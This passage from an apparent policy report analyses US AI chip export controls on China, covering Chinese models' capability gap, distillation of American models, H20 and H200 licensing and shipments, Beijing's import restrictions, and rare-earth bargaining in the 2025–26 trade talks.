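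Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Chinese developers lost access to smuggled Nvidia chips, rented ones, and the output of American models at the same time in November. If their next models are late, it will also be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from chips.

### The case that the controls failed

Kimi K3 is the best evidence for the view that the controls have not slowed Chinese frontier models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, and ranked above Opus 4.8 in general text tasks at 40 per cent lower cost. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as concluding that China had caught up. Nearly four years of controls did not prevent such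 a model, so it is fair to question what they achieved.

Defenders of the controls can answer that a rule takes years to have its full effect. Chinese developers could buy H800s until late 2023 and rent newer chips abroad until November 2026, and Huawei was still using stockpiled HBM in 2026. On this view, K3 is weak evidence of what Chinese developers can do without chips rented abroad, because it came out while that channel, the most important one, was still open.

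The lag in the controls' effects is real, but if the controls had such large gaps for four years, they can't have caused much of the American lead during that time. The argument also needs a date by which it could be proved wrong. The rule on rented chips takes full effect on 17 February 2027, and a training run takes about three months, so any effect on new models should be visible by the second half of 2027. If the rule has been enforced and Chinese developers are still only four to eight months behind at the end of that year, the lag will no longer be a good explanation for why the controls haven't slowed them more.

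### The case that they backfired

Critics also argue that the controls made Chinese AI more competitive, because developers that can't buy more chips have to use the ones they have more efficiently and can then sell a cheaper product. Chinese models do cost less to use, though the size of the advantage varies. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and found it cost less on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. AISI found a much larger difference against older and more expensive models. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

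Prices are poor evidence of efficiency, because a company can sell at a loss or accept a thinner margin. K3 also tends to use more tokens than its American rivals on the same task, according to thezvi, whereas a shortage of chips should encourage it to use fewer. American developers can also copy any better methods that Chinese developers find.

Open release may be another response to the controls. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes China as partly constrained by export controls and organised around open models and rapid deployment. A company without enough chips to serve the world can publish its weights and let others run the model on their own chips, though it earns less when they do. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens over 30 days in September and October, more than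 any other model. Open release has won Chinese developers a great deal of influence abroad, but that influence doesn't show that they trained their models as fast as they would have with more chips.

The most serious version of the argument concerns Chinese chipmaking. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the restrictions hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Without the controls, Alibaba and Tencent would have had little reason to buy Huawei's slower processors and put up with its software. Their orders now pay for Huawei's next generation of processors.

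However, China was already trying to replace foreign chips, and set up a national investment fund to do so in 2014. The controls increase demand for Chinese chips, but they also make those chips harder to produce by restricting the machines and memory that Chinese factories need. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to keep a very large advantage in total output until at least 2028. The controls have probably made China's chip industry larger than it would have been, but so far the industry has not replaced what Chinese developers lost, although that could change over ten years.

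### What distillation can replace

Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, which lets its developer benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as one way Chinese developers try to make up for a large and growing deficit in computing power. If so, distillation hides some of the effect of the chip controls.

In April 2026, the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in September it named six of them. Officials said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets followed.

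China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation baseless. In October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) credited Chinese progress to basic research and sustained investment and demanded that Washington withdraw its measures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) instead calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

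Distillation is common. OpenAI, for example, makes its small models partly by distilling its large ones. The dispute is over taking a rival's output without permission, and the Fudan argument is not a denial that this happened. Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude is specific enough to take seriously, but it comes from a competitor and can't measure how much the data improved any particular Chinese model.

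Experiments with DeepSeek's R1 give some idea of what the technique can do. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics benchmarks (AIME and MATH) and one graduate-level science benchmark (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
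| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 nearly matched R1's score on MATH but scored about a third lower than R1 on GPQA, which requires more knowledge. The smallest distilled model scored little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on GPQA. Distillation can transfer a narrow skill with very little compute, but a developer that wants broad ability still has to train a large model first.

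A developer also has to do its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who says a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of tasks. Collecting the teacher model's answers and training on them takes chips too. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes Anthropic's finding that distillation at scale requires substantial compute, so chip controls also limit distillation.

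Distilled models can also be uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at coding. This is plausible because the public versions of the best American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so provide few examples to copy. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into training K3 for hacking.

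The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American companies are now also aggressively restricting access to their models. Chinese developers will therefore need more compute of their own just as the supply of rented chips shrinks.

### How large the effect probably is

The measured gap gives a rough upper limit for the effect on training. If American developers would have led anyway, which their money and early start make likely, the controls can't have delayed Chinese models by more than the gap. Up to mid-2026, that means a slowdown of between zero and eight months.

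Growth in training compute allows a second estimate. At the frontier it has grown about fivefold a year, so a doubling takes

log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months.

If free access to chips would have doubled a leading Chinese developer's compute, and its compute was growing at that pace, the controls set its compute back about five months. The delay in capability would be shorter, because algorithms also improve during those months. The same formula gives 17 months for a tenfold shortage, which is about the shortage Epoch AI estimates. The measured gap is much smaller than 17 months, which fits the evidence that Chinese developers have made up part of the difference with better algorithms, copying and distillation. A slowdown of a few months is therefore most plausible for models released by mid-2026. The slowdown could have been close to zero for a startup that was mainly short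 of money, and it will probably grow in 2027 if BIS enforces the rule on rented chips.

The effect on serving users is easier to see. Moonshot turned away new subscribers in July, DeepSeek limited conversations in November, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. Popular services can run short of chips without export controls, but Chinese companies, unlike American ones, can't respond by ordering more of Nvidia's best chips. Publishing a model's weights reduces the harm to foreign users, who can switch to another host, but it does less for the developer's income or for customers who depend on the developer's own service.

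The effect on research may be the largest, and it is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the discoveries that researchers would have made with more chips. Experiments take up most of a developer's R&D computing, so in a shortage researchers test fewer ideas, and at a smaller scale. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that China still lags in original innovation, though the lag could have many causes besides chips. Epoch AI expects a shortage to do more harm as AI models do more of the research. A company with more chips could then run more of these AI researchers, and its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in computing power stayed the same.

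## What Beijing asks for, and why it has held back licensed chips

In November 2026, while Chinese AI companies were warning investors about a shortage of computing power, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were reportedly in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet let them into the mainland. The government has objected to American chip controls since 2022. Comparing the relief it has asked for with the relief Washington has offered helps explain why it has held back these chips.

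### Kinds of relief

Relief is any easing of an export control. It ranges from permission for one sale to the end of a whole rule.

| Kind of relief | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | An exporter may ship a set quantity to a named buyer | About ten Chinese companies may buy H200s |
| Licensing policy | BIS judges applications by an easier standard | Case-by-case review of the H200 since January 2026 |
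| Higher threshold | Slower chips no longer need a licence | None for China so far |
| Removal from a list | A company can receive ordinary American goods again | None for Huawei, on the Entity List since 2019 |
| Suspension | BIS stops applying a rule for a time | The Affiliates Rule, which extends the controls on listed firms to companies they own by half or more |
| Repeal | The rule disappears | Most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

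A licence is the narrowest of these, because it covers a fixed number of chips and BIS can refuse the next application. A higher threshold would let any exporter sell chips below it without a licence. BIS would have to raise two thresholds to exempt the H200, because the chip's TPP of 15,832 exceeds the limit of 4,800 and its performance density of about 19 exceeds the limit of 5.92.

Washington can also decide not to impose a new restriction, which can be worth as much to a company as easing an existing one. The Commerce Department has held off on adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that the department had added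 no Chinese company since October, the longest pause in more than a decade.

### What Beijing has asked for

The Chinese government doesn't publish a full list of demands, but its complaints are fairly specific. In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM, put more than 100 Chinese companies on the Entity List, and extended its controls on chipmaking machines made in other countries. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) objected to all three measures in one statement, calling them "economic coercion" and accusing the United States of using "long-arm jurisdiction" to interfere in China's trade with third countries. Chinese officials use "long-arm jurisdiction" to describe American rules that bind foreign companies, such as the foreign direct product rule.

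China's request about memory became more concrete in August 2025. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the US to relax export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal, ahead of a possible meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

This request overlaps with the complaint about third countries. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM mostly in South Korea, but American law stops them from selling it to Huawei. The same law stops TSMC from manufacturing Huawei's processors in Taiwan. If Washington stopped claiming authority over foreign-made goods, Seoul and Taipei could decide for themselves what to allow, and Beijing could pressure them directly.

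Removal from the Entity List would help in a different way, because the AI chip rules cover particular products, while a listing can cut a company off from almost all American goods and technology, including spare parts and design software. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. Beijing feared that the Affiliates Rule would extend these restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries. As soon as BIS announced the rule in September 2025, MOFCOM demanded that Washington withdraw it.

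Finished American chips feature much less in these complaints. When Washington agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, MOFCOM said Washington had offered this on its own initiative. It then told the Americans to abandon their "zero-sum mentality" and remove other restrictions, and criticised the warning BIS had issued in May about using Huawei's Ascend chips. This response suggests that Beijing was not desperate for H20s.

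### Why memory may be worth more than finished chips

SMIC can already make Huawei's processors, but Huawei lacks the HBM to finish them. If Beijing cared only about computing power, it would prefer to get that memory inside American chips, because each stack yields more of it there. An H200 carries six stacks, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong contain 3.6 million. A Huawei 910C needs eight, so the same memory would supply 450,000 of them. Each has about four-fifths of the H200's 16-bit speed, so together they would match about 360,000 H200s.

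High-bandwidth memory (HBM) becomes a better concession for China than licensed chips if China can buy a lot of it. Patel and colleagues estimated that with ample HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. The extra chips would have the computing power of about 3.8 million H200s. They would also need about 38 million stacks of HBM, and no supplier has that much to spare. Nvidia would need only a quarter more than that to make 5.9 million chips with eight stacks each. But even a quarter of the 38 million stacks would give China about as much computing power as all the American chips that BIS approved for sale there up to May 2026.

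Memory has other advantages for Beijing. When a Chinese company buys an H200, most of the money goes to Nvidia, and the buyer's engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. When it buys an Ascend with Korean memory, Huawei and SMIC earn money and gain experience, and the buyer has a reason to help fix Huawei's software. Washington could later cut off the memory too, but by then China would have more developers used to working with Ascends and be closer to making enough HBM itself.

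### The H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed only for the Chinese market. As a result, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. Chinese companies had bought almost 1.5 million H20s by then.

Washington reversed itself in mid-July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting, and that it was one reason regulators turned against the chip.

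On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, hidden features that would let an outsider track or control it. The regulator pointed to proposals in the US Congress to make advanced chips report their location. A chip could do this by answering a coded message from a server whose position is known. The answer can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. This could reveal that a chip had been smuggled, but switching it off from abroad would need a separate mechanism. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had a location feature or a remote off switch, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches.

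In August, Trump announced that the US government would take 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. That month, according to Bloomberg, Chinese officials sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. Beijing published no ban, so it could tighten, relax or deny these private instructions as it liked. In September, the Financial Times reported, the internet regulator told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

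Nvidia had told investors it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter, but those orders never came, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. By late October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the new licences, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The American government's 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million.

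### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the money going to the United States. BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January.

The United States requires an American laboratory to test samples of the H200 on US soil, which makes the government's payment easier to collect. Lawyers doubted that the 15 per cent fee on the H20 was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import it into the United States for testing, and the government can charge a 25 per cent import tariff. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers. It could afford to pay, since its gross margin across all products was 75 per cent.

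A sale now needs permission from both governments. In China, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, must approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In January, Chinese customs officers began turning the chips away. By May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

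Deliveries started in the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

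The Chinese government attached conditions of its own. In July, The Information reported that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. According to the Financial Times, regulators also wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland and steered them towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong can't supply enough electricity for so many chips. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers.

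AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the effect on prices. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Some chips were also reaching the mainland through intermediaries. A large gap between official and unofficial prices is typical of a quota, because buyers want more chips than the government will let in, and those who already have some can charge much more.

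Huang resigned on 12 November. Five days later Colette Kress, the finance chief who took over temporarily, told investors that Nvidia had stopped sending licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Commerce Department had finalised a new AI export rule the day before (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*), but neither Nvidia nor the department has linked the rule to the halt.

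Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). He had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, so his return may make new shipments more likely, though he can't grant either of the approvals they need.

### How many H200s reached China

The published figures for licensed chips range from "very few" to 3.4 million, largely because they measure different things. Two of them come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the dates and some of the buyers.

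| Period or date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to ship | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | Chips that the US approved | AsiaOne |
| July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | H200s that Beijing might admit | The Information |
| Quarter to 26 July | Under $890 million | Nvidia's Hopper shipments to China | Nvidia |
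| August | About 20,000 | H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent | Deccan Chronicle |
| August | About 500,000 | H200s Nvidia held, mostly built for China | Tom's Hardware |
| Quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China | AsiaOne |
| Early November | About 600,000 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | AsiaOne |

BIS could not have approved all 3.4 million chips under its rule. A company may ship to China at most half as many of a product as it sells for use in the United States, so exporting 3.4 million chips would have required 6.8 million American sales. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Some requests may also have overlapped, if two suppliers applied to serve the same customer.

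The 879,000 approved chips average about 88,000 for each of ten buyers. That is close to the reported limit per company, which King puts at 75,000 and the Financial Times at up to 100,000. Alibaba's approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips, and Tencent's were for twice that, 150,000. Tencent might have had two licences, or the records might count H200s and AMD chips separately.

Approvals are also a poor guide to deliveries. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, received 31 per cent of the approvals. The records don't show how many of these chips went to China, though Chris McGuire, a former US official, criticised the approvals as if the chips were already there. His objection to the approvals themselves still stands, because the companies could have taken delivery if Beijing had let them.

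Nvidia's revenue gives a better idea of how many chips it sold. A year ago, an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan on the mainland, or roughly $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. If Nvidia received between $25,000 and $35,000 for each licensed H200, its $2.4 billion of sales represents 69,000 to 96,000 chips. The previous quarter adds at most 36,000. Nvidia therefore sold no more than about 130,000 chips, or 15 per cent of what Washington had approved. This is consistent with reports that several large companies had received about 10,000 each, if some of the chips sold were still in Hong Kong.

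The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is the hardest to reconcile with the others. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia needs a licence to send chips there too. Kessler said in July that hardly any had gone, and Nvidia told investors in August that it had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments". Most of the 600,000 would therefore have had to arrive between August and early November without appearing in Nvidia's sales. That is possible if Nvidia or its distributors still own them. The reporters may also have heard about much the same stock that the Financial Times described in August, when Nvidia was holding about 500,000 chips. The Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous people and is safer to treat as a rough estimate of the chips meant for China than as a count of chips already sold there.

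### The policy of self-reliance

China was trying to replace foreign chips before the American controls began, but the effort has become more urgent. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that China must master high-end chips and basic software. The Party's proposals for the 2026 to 2030 economic plan call for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies.

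The government supports this aim with money and guaranteed customers. The national chip investment fund started a third phase in 2024, with 344 billion yuan. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that sites less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. The cuts partly offset the cost of the extra power these chips use for the same work.

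Restricting imports helps Huawei in the same way the American controls do, by sending it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. But restricting imports hurts China's AI developers, who have to train and serve their models on fewer or worse chips until Huawei catches up.

State media present the policy as a success that American pressure only speeds up. *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who expect new American restrictions to lead to more innovation at home. But Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company reports and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that were designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026). Local governments backed some of them. The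 total includes buildings, power systems and unfinished projects, so the chips themselves are worth much less.

### Four explanations for the import restrictions

Chinese officials have not explained in detail why they restrict the H200, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what those officials do. The four most plausible explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What Beijing should do |
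|---|---|
| It is protecting Chinese chipmakers | Keep out chips that compete with Chinese ones and admit those that don't |
| It distrusts the hardware | Keep Nvidia's chips away from important work, including the ones already in China |
| It is holding out for better chips | Refuse the H200 until Washington offers Nvidia's newer Blackwells |
| It is rationing foreign chips | Admit small numbers for chosen companies and purposes |

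Beijing's different treatment of the H20 and the H200 is good evidence that it is protecting Chinese chipmakers, rather than simply trying to reduce the number of American chips. The H20 is good at inference, which is also what Chinese companies mostly use Huawei's chips for, and Beijing discouraged nearly all purchases of it. The H200 is good at training, which developers have struggled to do on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Beijing has admitted some for that purpose while telling companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

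But Huawei hardly needs protection now, since it can't make enough chips to meet demand. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so keeping them out deprives Chinese developers of a lot of capacity. Blocking them makes sense only if Beijing is thinking several years ahead. Developers who build around Nvidia's software now will be reluctant to switch in 2028, when Huawei may have enough memory to make the chips they need.

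Beijing's response to a large order for another Nvidia product will test this explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards are slow enough to export under the American rules. If Beijing lets them in, they could take far more business from Chinese chipmakers than the H200 has. If it blocks them, as it did the RTX Pro 6000D, that would strengthen the case that it is protecting those chipmakers.

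Distrust of the hardware explains less of Beijing's reluctance. If Beijing believed that Nvidia's chips had back doors, it would not want ByteDance and DeepSeek to train their best models on them. It would also have to worry about the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies already own. Officials have told some state-funded data centres to remove foreign chips, which fits a security concern. But they left open whether more advanced projects could keep theirs, even though the chips would be no safer there. The summons of July 2025 may well have reflected a sincere worry about American location tracking, but it also gave Beijing a convenient way to discourage purchases without admitting to protectionism.

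Beijing has much better reasons to distrust the supply. Washington changed its terms for the H20 three times between April and August 2025, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 eleven months after Trump allowed it. A Chinese company that had designed its data centres around either chip would have had to change its plans each time. If this distrust guides Beijing's policy, it should accept American chips as a supplement but refuse to depend on them, which is close to what it has done.

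Beijing may have refused the H200 to bargain for Blackwells, but if so, it gave way before it got them. It started admitting H200s in the summer of 2026, when Washington still would not sell Blackwells to China, and its known requests are about memory and listed companies. The market does offer some support for the bargaining explanation. Chinese companies clearly want Blackwells, since smugglers charge more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times as much as for one with H200s. These companies have also been able to rent Blackwells abroad, which made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200.

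Rationing best fits the events since July 2026. The state planner decides on each purchase, the reported total is under 200,000 chips, the first deliveries were of about 10,000 chips each, and the recipients are supposed to use them for training. A single developer with all 200,000 chips could just about repeat the training of Grok 4 in 90 days. If ten companies divided the chips, each could pre-train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro about five times in the same period. That would help several developers, but all of them would still need domestic chips.

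However, rationing alone doesn't explain why Beijing wants to limit purchases, why it discouraged the H20 almost completely, or why it turned away every H200 for the first half of 2026. Protecting domestic chipmakers explains the H20 decision, and distrust of American supply explains why Beijing limits even the chips that Huawei can't replace. Beijing most likely wants its developers to have only enough American chips to stay competitive in training, because every further purchase delays the day when they can do without them.

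On this account, Beijing is consistent when it demands relief from export controls and then blocks imports of licensed chips. HBM, chipmaking machines and removals from the Entity List would help China make its own chips, whereas the H200 licences give Chinese companies a reason to keep buying from Nvidia, on terms that Washington can change. The two policies also come from different parts of the government. MOFCOM negotiates with the Americans, while the state planner looks after Chinese industry.

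From 17 February 2027, the new American rule should reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad, making the H200s in Hong Kong more valuable to them. If the state planner then lets most of those chips in, it was probably using its restrictions to gain time while companies could easily rent chips abroad. If it keeps them out while Chinese models fall further behind, it gives building a domestic chip industry a higher priority than China's AI developers would like.

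## Leverage and the trade talks of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 Beijing answered American chip controls with complaints and fairly small acts of retaliation, which had little effect. In April 2025 it began restricting rare earth exports, and within three months Washington had lifted several of its newest export controls to get supplies moving again. Beijing's chances of obtaining what it wants more than the removal of those controls, such as foreign memory chips, depend partly on whether it can repeat that success.

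Leverage is the ability to get a concession by offering to remove a burden on the other side or threatening to impose one.

### Threats, assurances and chokepoints

Much of the writing about leverage between states starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling noticed that carrying out a threat usually hurts the one who made it. If China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) stops rare-earth exports, Chinese refiners lose sales and foreign buyers look for other suppliers. A threat to stop exports therefore works only if Washington believes Beijing would accept those losses.

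Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give way visibly. Beijing tries to deter Washington when it warns against new chip controls, and to compel it when it withholds rare earths until Washington lifts an existing control.

Schelling pointed out that a threat must come with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. There is no reason to obey an armed man who will shoot either way. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises to hold back less credible. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) calls this the assurance dilemma.

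The law lets BIS change its export controls without advance notice or public comment, as the agency notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). This makes a threat of new controls easy to believe, but it also means that no Chinese company can be sure a licence policy will last.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) traces this kind of leverage to the few hubs that many trade and financial networks run through. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect, or learn from what passes through it, the panopticon effect. American companies dominate chip-design software and several kinds of chipmaking machine, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. Licensing also gives both governments some information, because applicants have to name their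 customers and describe what the goods are for. This helps officials work out where a refusal would hurt most.

### A small example

Suppose Beijing values the easing of one chip control at 10 and Washington values keeping that control at 6, on a common scale that also covers the other things they want. Beijing would give up to 10 in return and Washington would accept anything above 6, so there is room for a deal. If Beijing offered rare-earth licences or soybean purchases that both sides valued at 8, each would gain 2.

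If Huawei's chips then improve until the relief is worth only 5 to Beijing, no terms would suit both governments. The same is true if Beijing sees an even chance that Washington will take the relief back before China gains anything from it, because the expected value is then 0.5 × 10 = 5. For the two to agree, Beijing would have to be more than 60 per cent confident that China would benefit before Washington withdrew the relief.

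| Situation | Worth to Beijing | Cost to Washington | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief lasts and China has no substitute | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Chinese chips replace half the benefit | 5 | 6 | None |
| Beijing sees an even chance that relief lasts | 5 | 6 | None |

The last row, where the deal fails, assumes that Washington means to keep its word but Beijing doubts that it will. If Washington also expected to reverse itself, it would expect to give up less, and a deal might be possible again. Doubt also matters less for a single shipment of chips, which Washington can't take back, than for a continuing supply that a company has to plan its data centres around.

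Negotiators can limit the damage from distrust by trading in instalments. If the relief is split into twelve monthly parts, each part is worth about 0.83 to Beijing, which gives up about 0.67 in return, while Washington loses 0.5 by granting it. If one side stops, the other loses at most a month's worth. But relief that may end next month is worth much less to companies.

A government can also create something to trade by imposing a new control and offering to lift it in return for a concession. If a new US control hurts Beijing more than the concession would, Beijing has reason to agree, and Washington gains the concession just by returning to its earlier policy. Beijing can use the same tactic, and both governments did so in 2025.

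### Rare earths for chip-design software

China's earlier attempt at retaliation was directly connected to AI chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), MOFCOM issued Announcement No. 46. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the announcement's second clause in principle bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightens checks on graphite. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in some chips and in optical equipment. Washington did not ease the memory controls in response.

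Restrictions on rare earths hurt more. On 4 April 2025 MOFCOM began to require export licences for seven of them in retaliation for Donald Trump's new tariffs, according to *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, small amounts of which keep strong magnets from losing their force when hot. Car motors and missile parts need such magnets. A factory may spend very little on them and still have to stop work without them, so the harm can be far larger than the value of the trade.

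A licence requirement is also easier to adjust than a ban. Officials can approve applications slowly, approve them for some industries but not others, or ask for more documents, and outsiders cannot tell exactly when a refusal has happened.

By then the two countries had put tariffs of more than 100 per cent on each other's goods. At talks in Geneva that ended on 11 May, they agreed to a 90-day truce. CSIS says the agreement included restoring American companies' access to rare earths, but that American manufacturers soon began shutting down production because of shortages. Washington blamed China's slow licensing and accused Beijing of breaking its assurances. MOFCOM replied in early June that Washington had broken the agreement first, citing among other things the warning about Huawei's Ascend chips that BIS had issued within days of the talks.

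Washington had meanwhile imposed new controls of its own. In late May it told chip-design software companies that they needed licences to sell to China. Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA supply most of this software, which engineers use to lay out and check the billions of transistors in a modern processor. Washington also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that both sides' measures fell outside the proper purpose of export controls and were "merely bargaining chips". The ethane restriction is the best evidence for this, since ethane has no clear military significance.

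According to CSIS, China promised in London in June to issue rare-earth licences, and in return the United States promised to lift its new controls and allow licensed exports of Nvidia's H20. Washington lifted the software controls in early July.

US and Chinese officials disagree about whether the H20 was part of the bargain. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July that Washington had put the chip into the deal over magnets, while MOFCOM said that Washington had allowed the sales on its own initiative. Both had reasons for their versions. Lutnick was defending the sale of a chip that the US government had blocked in April, and MOFCOM would not have wanted to count the sales as a US concession when Beijing was about to discourage companies from buying the chip. If Lutnick was right, this is the only known case in which Washington traded access to AI chips for a Chinese concession,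 though it would only have been restoring access it had recently cut off.

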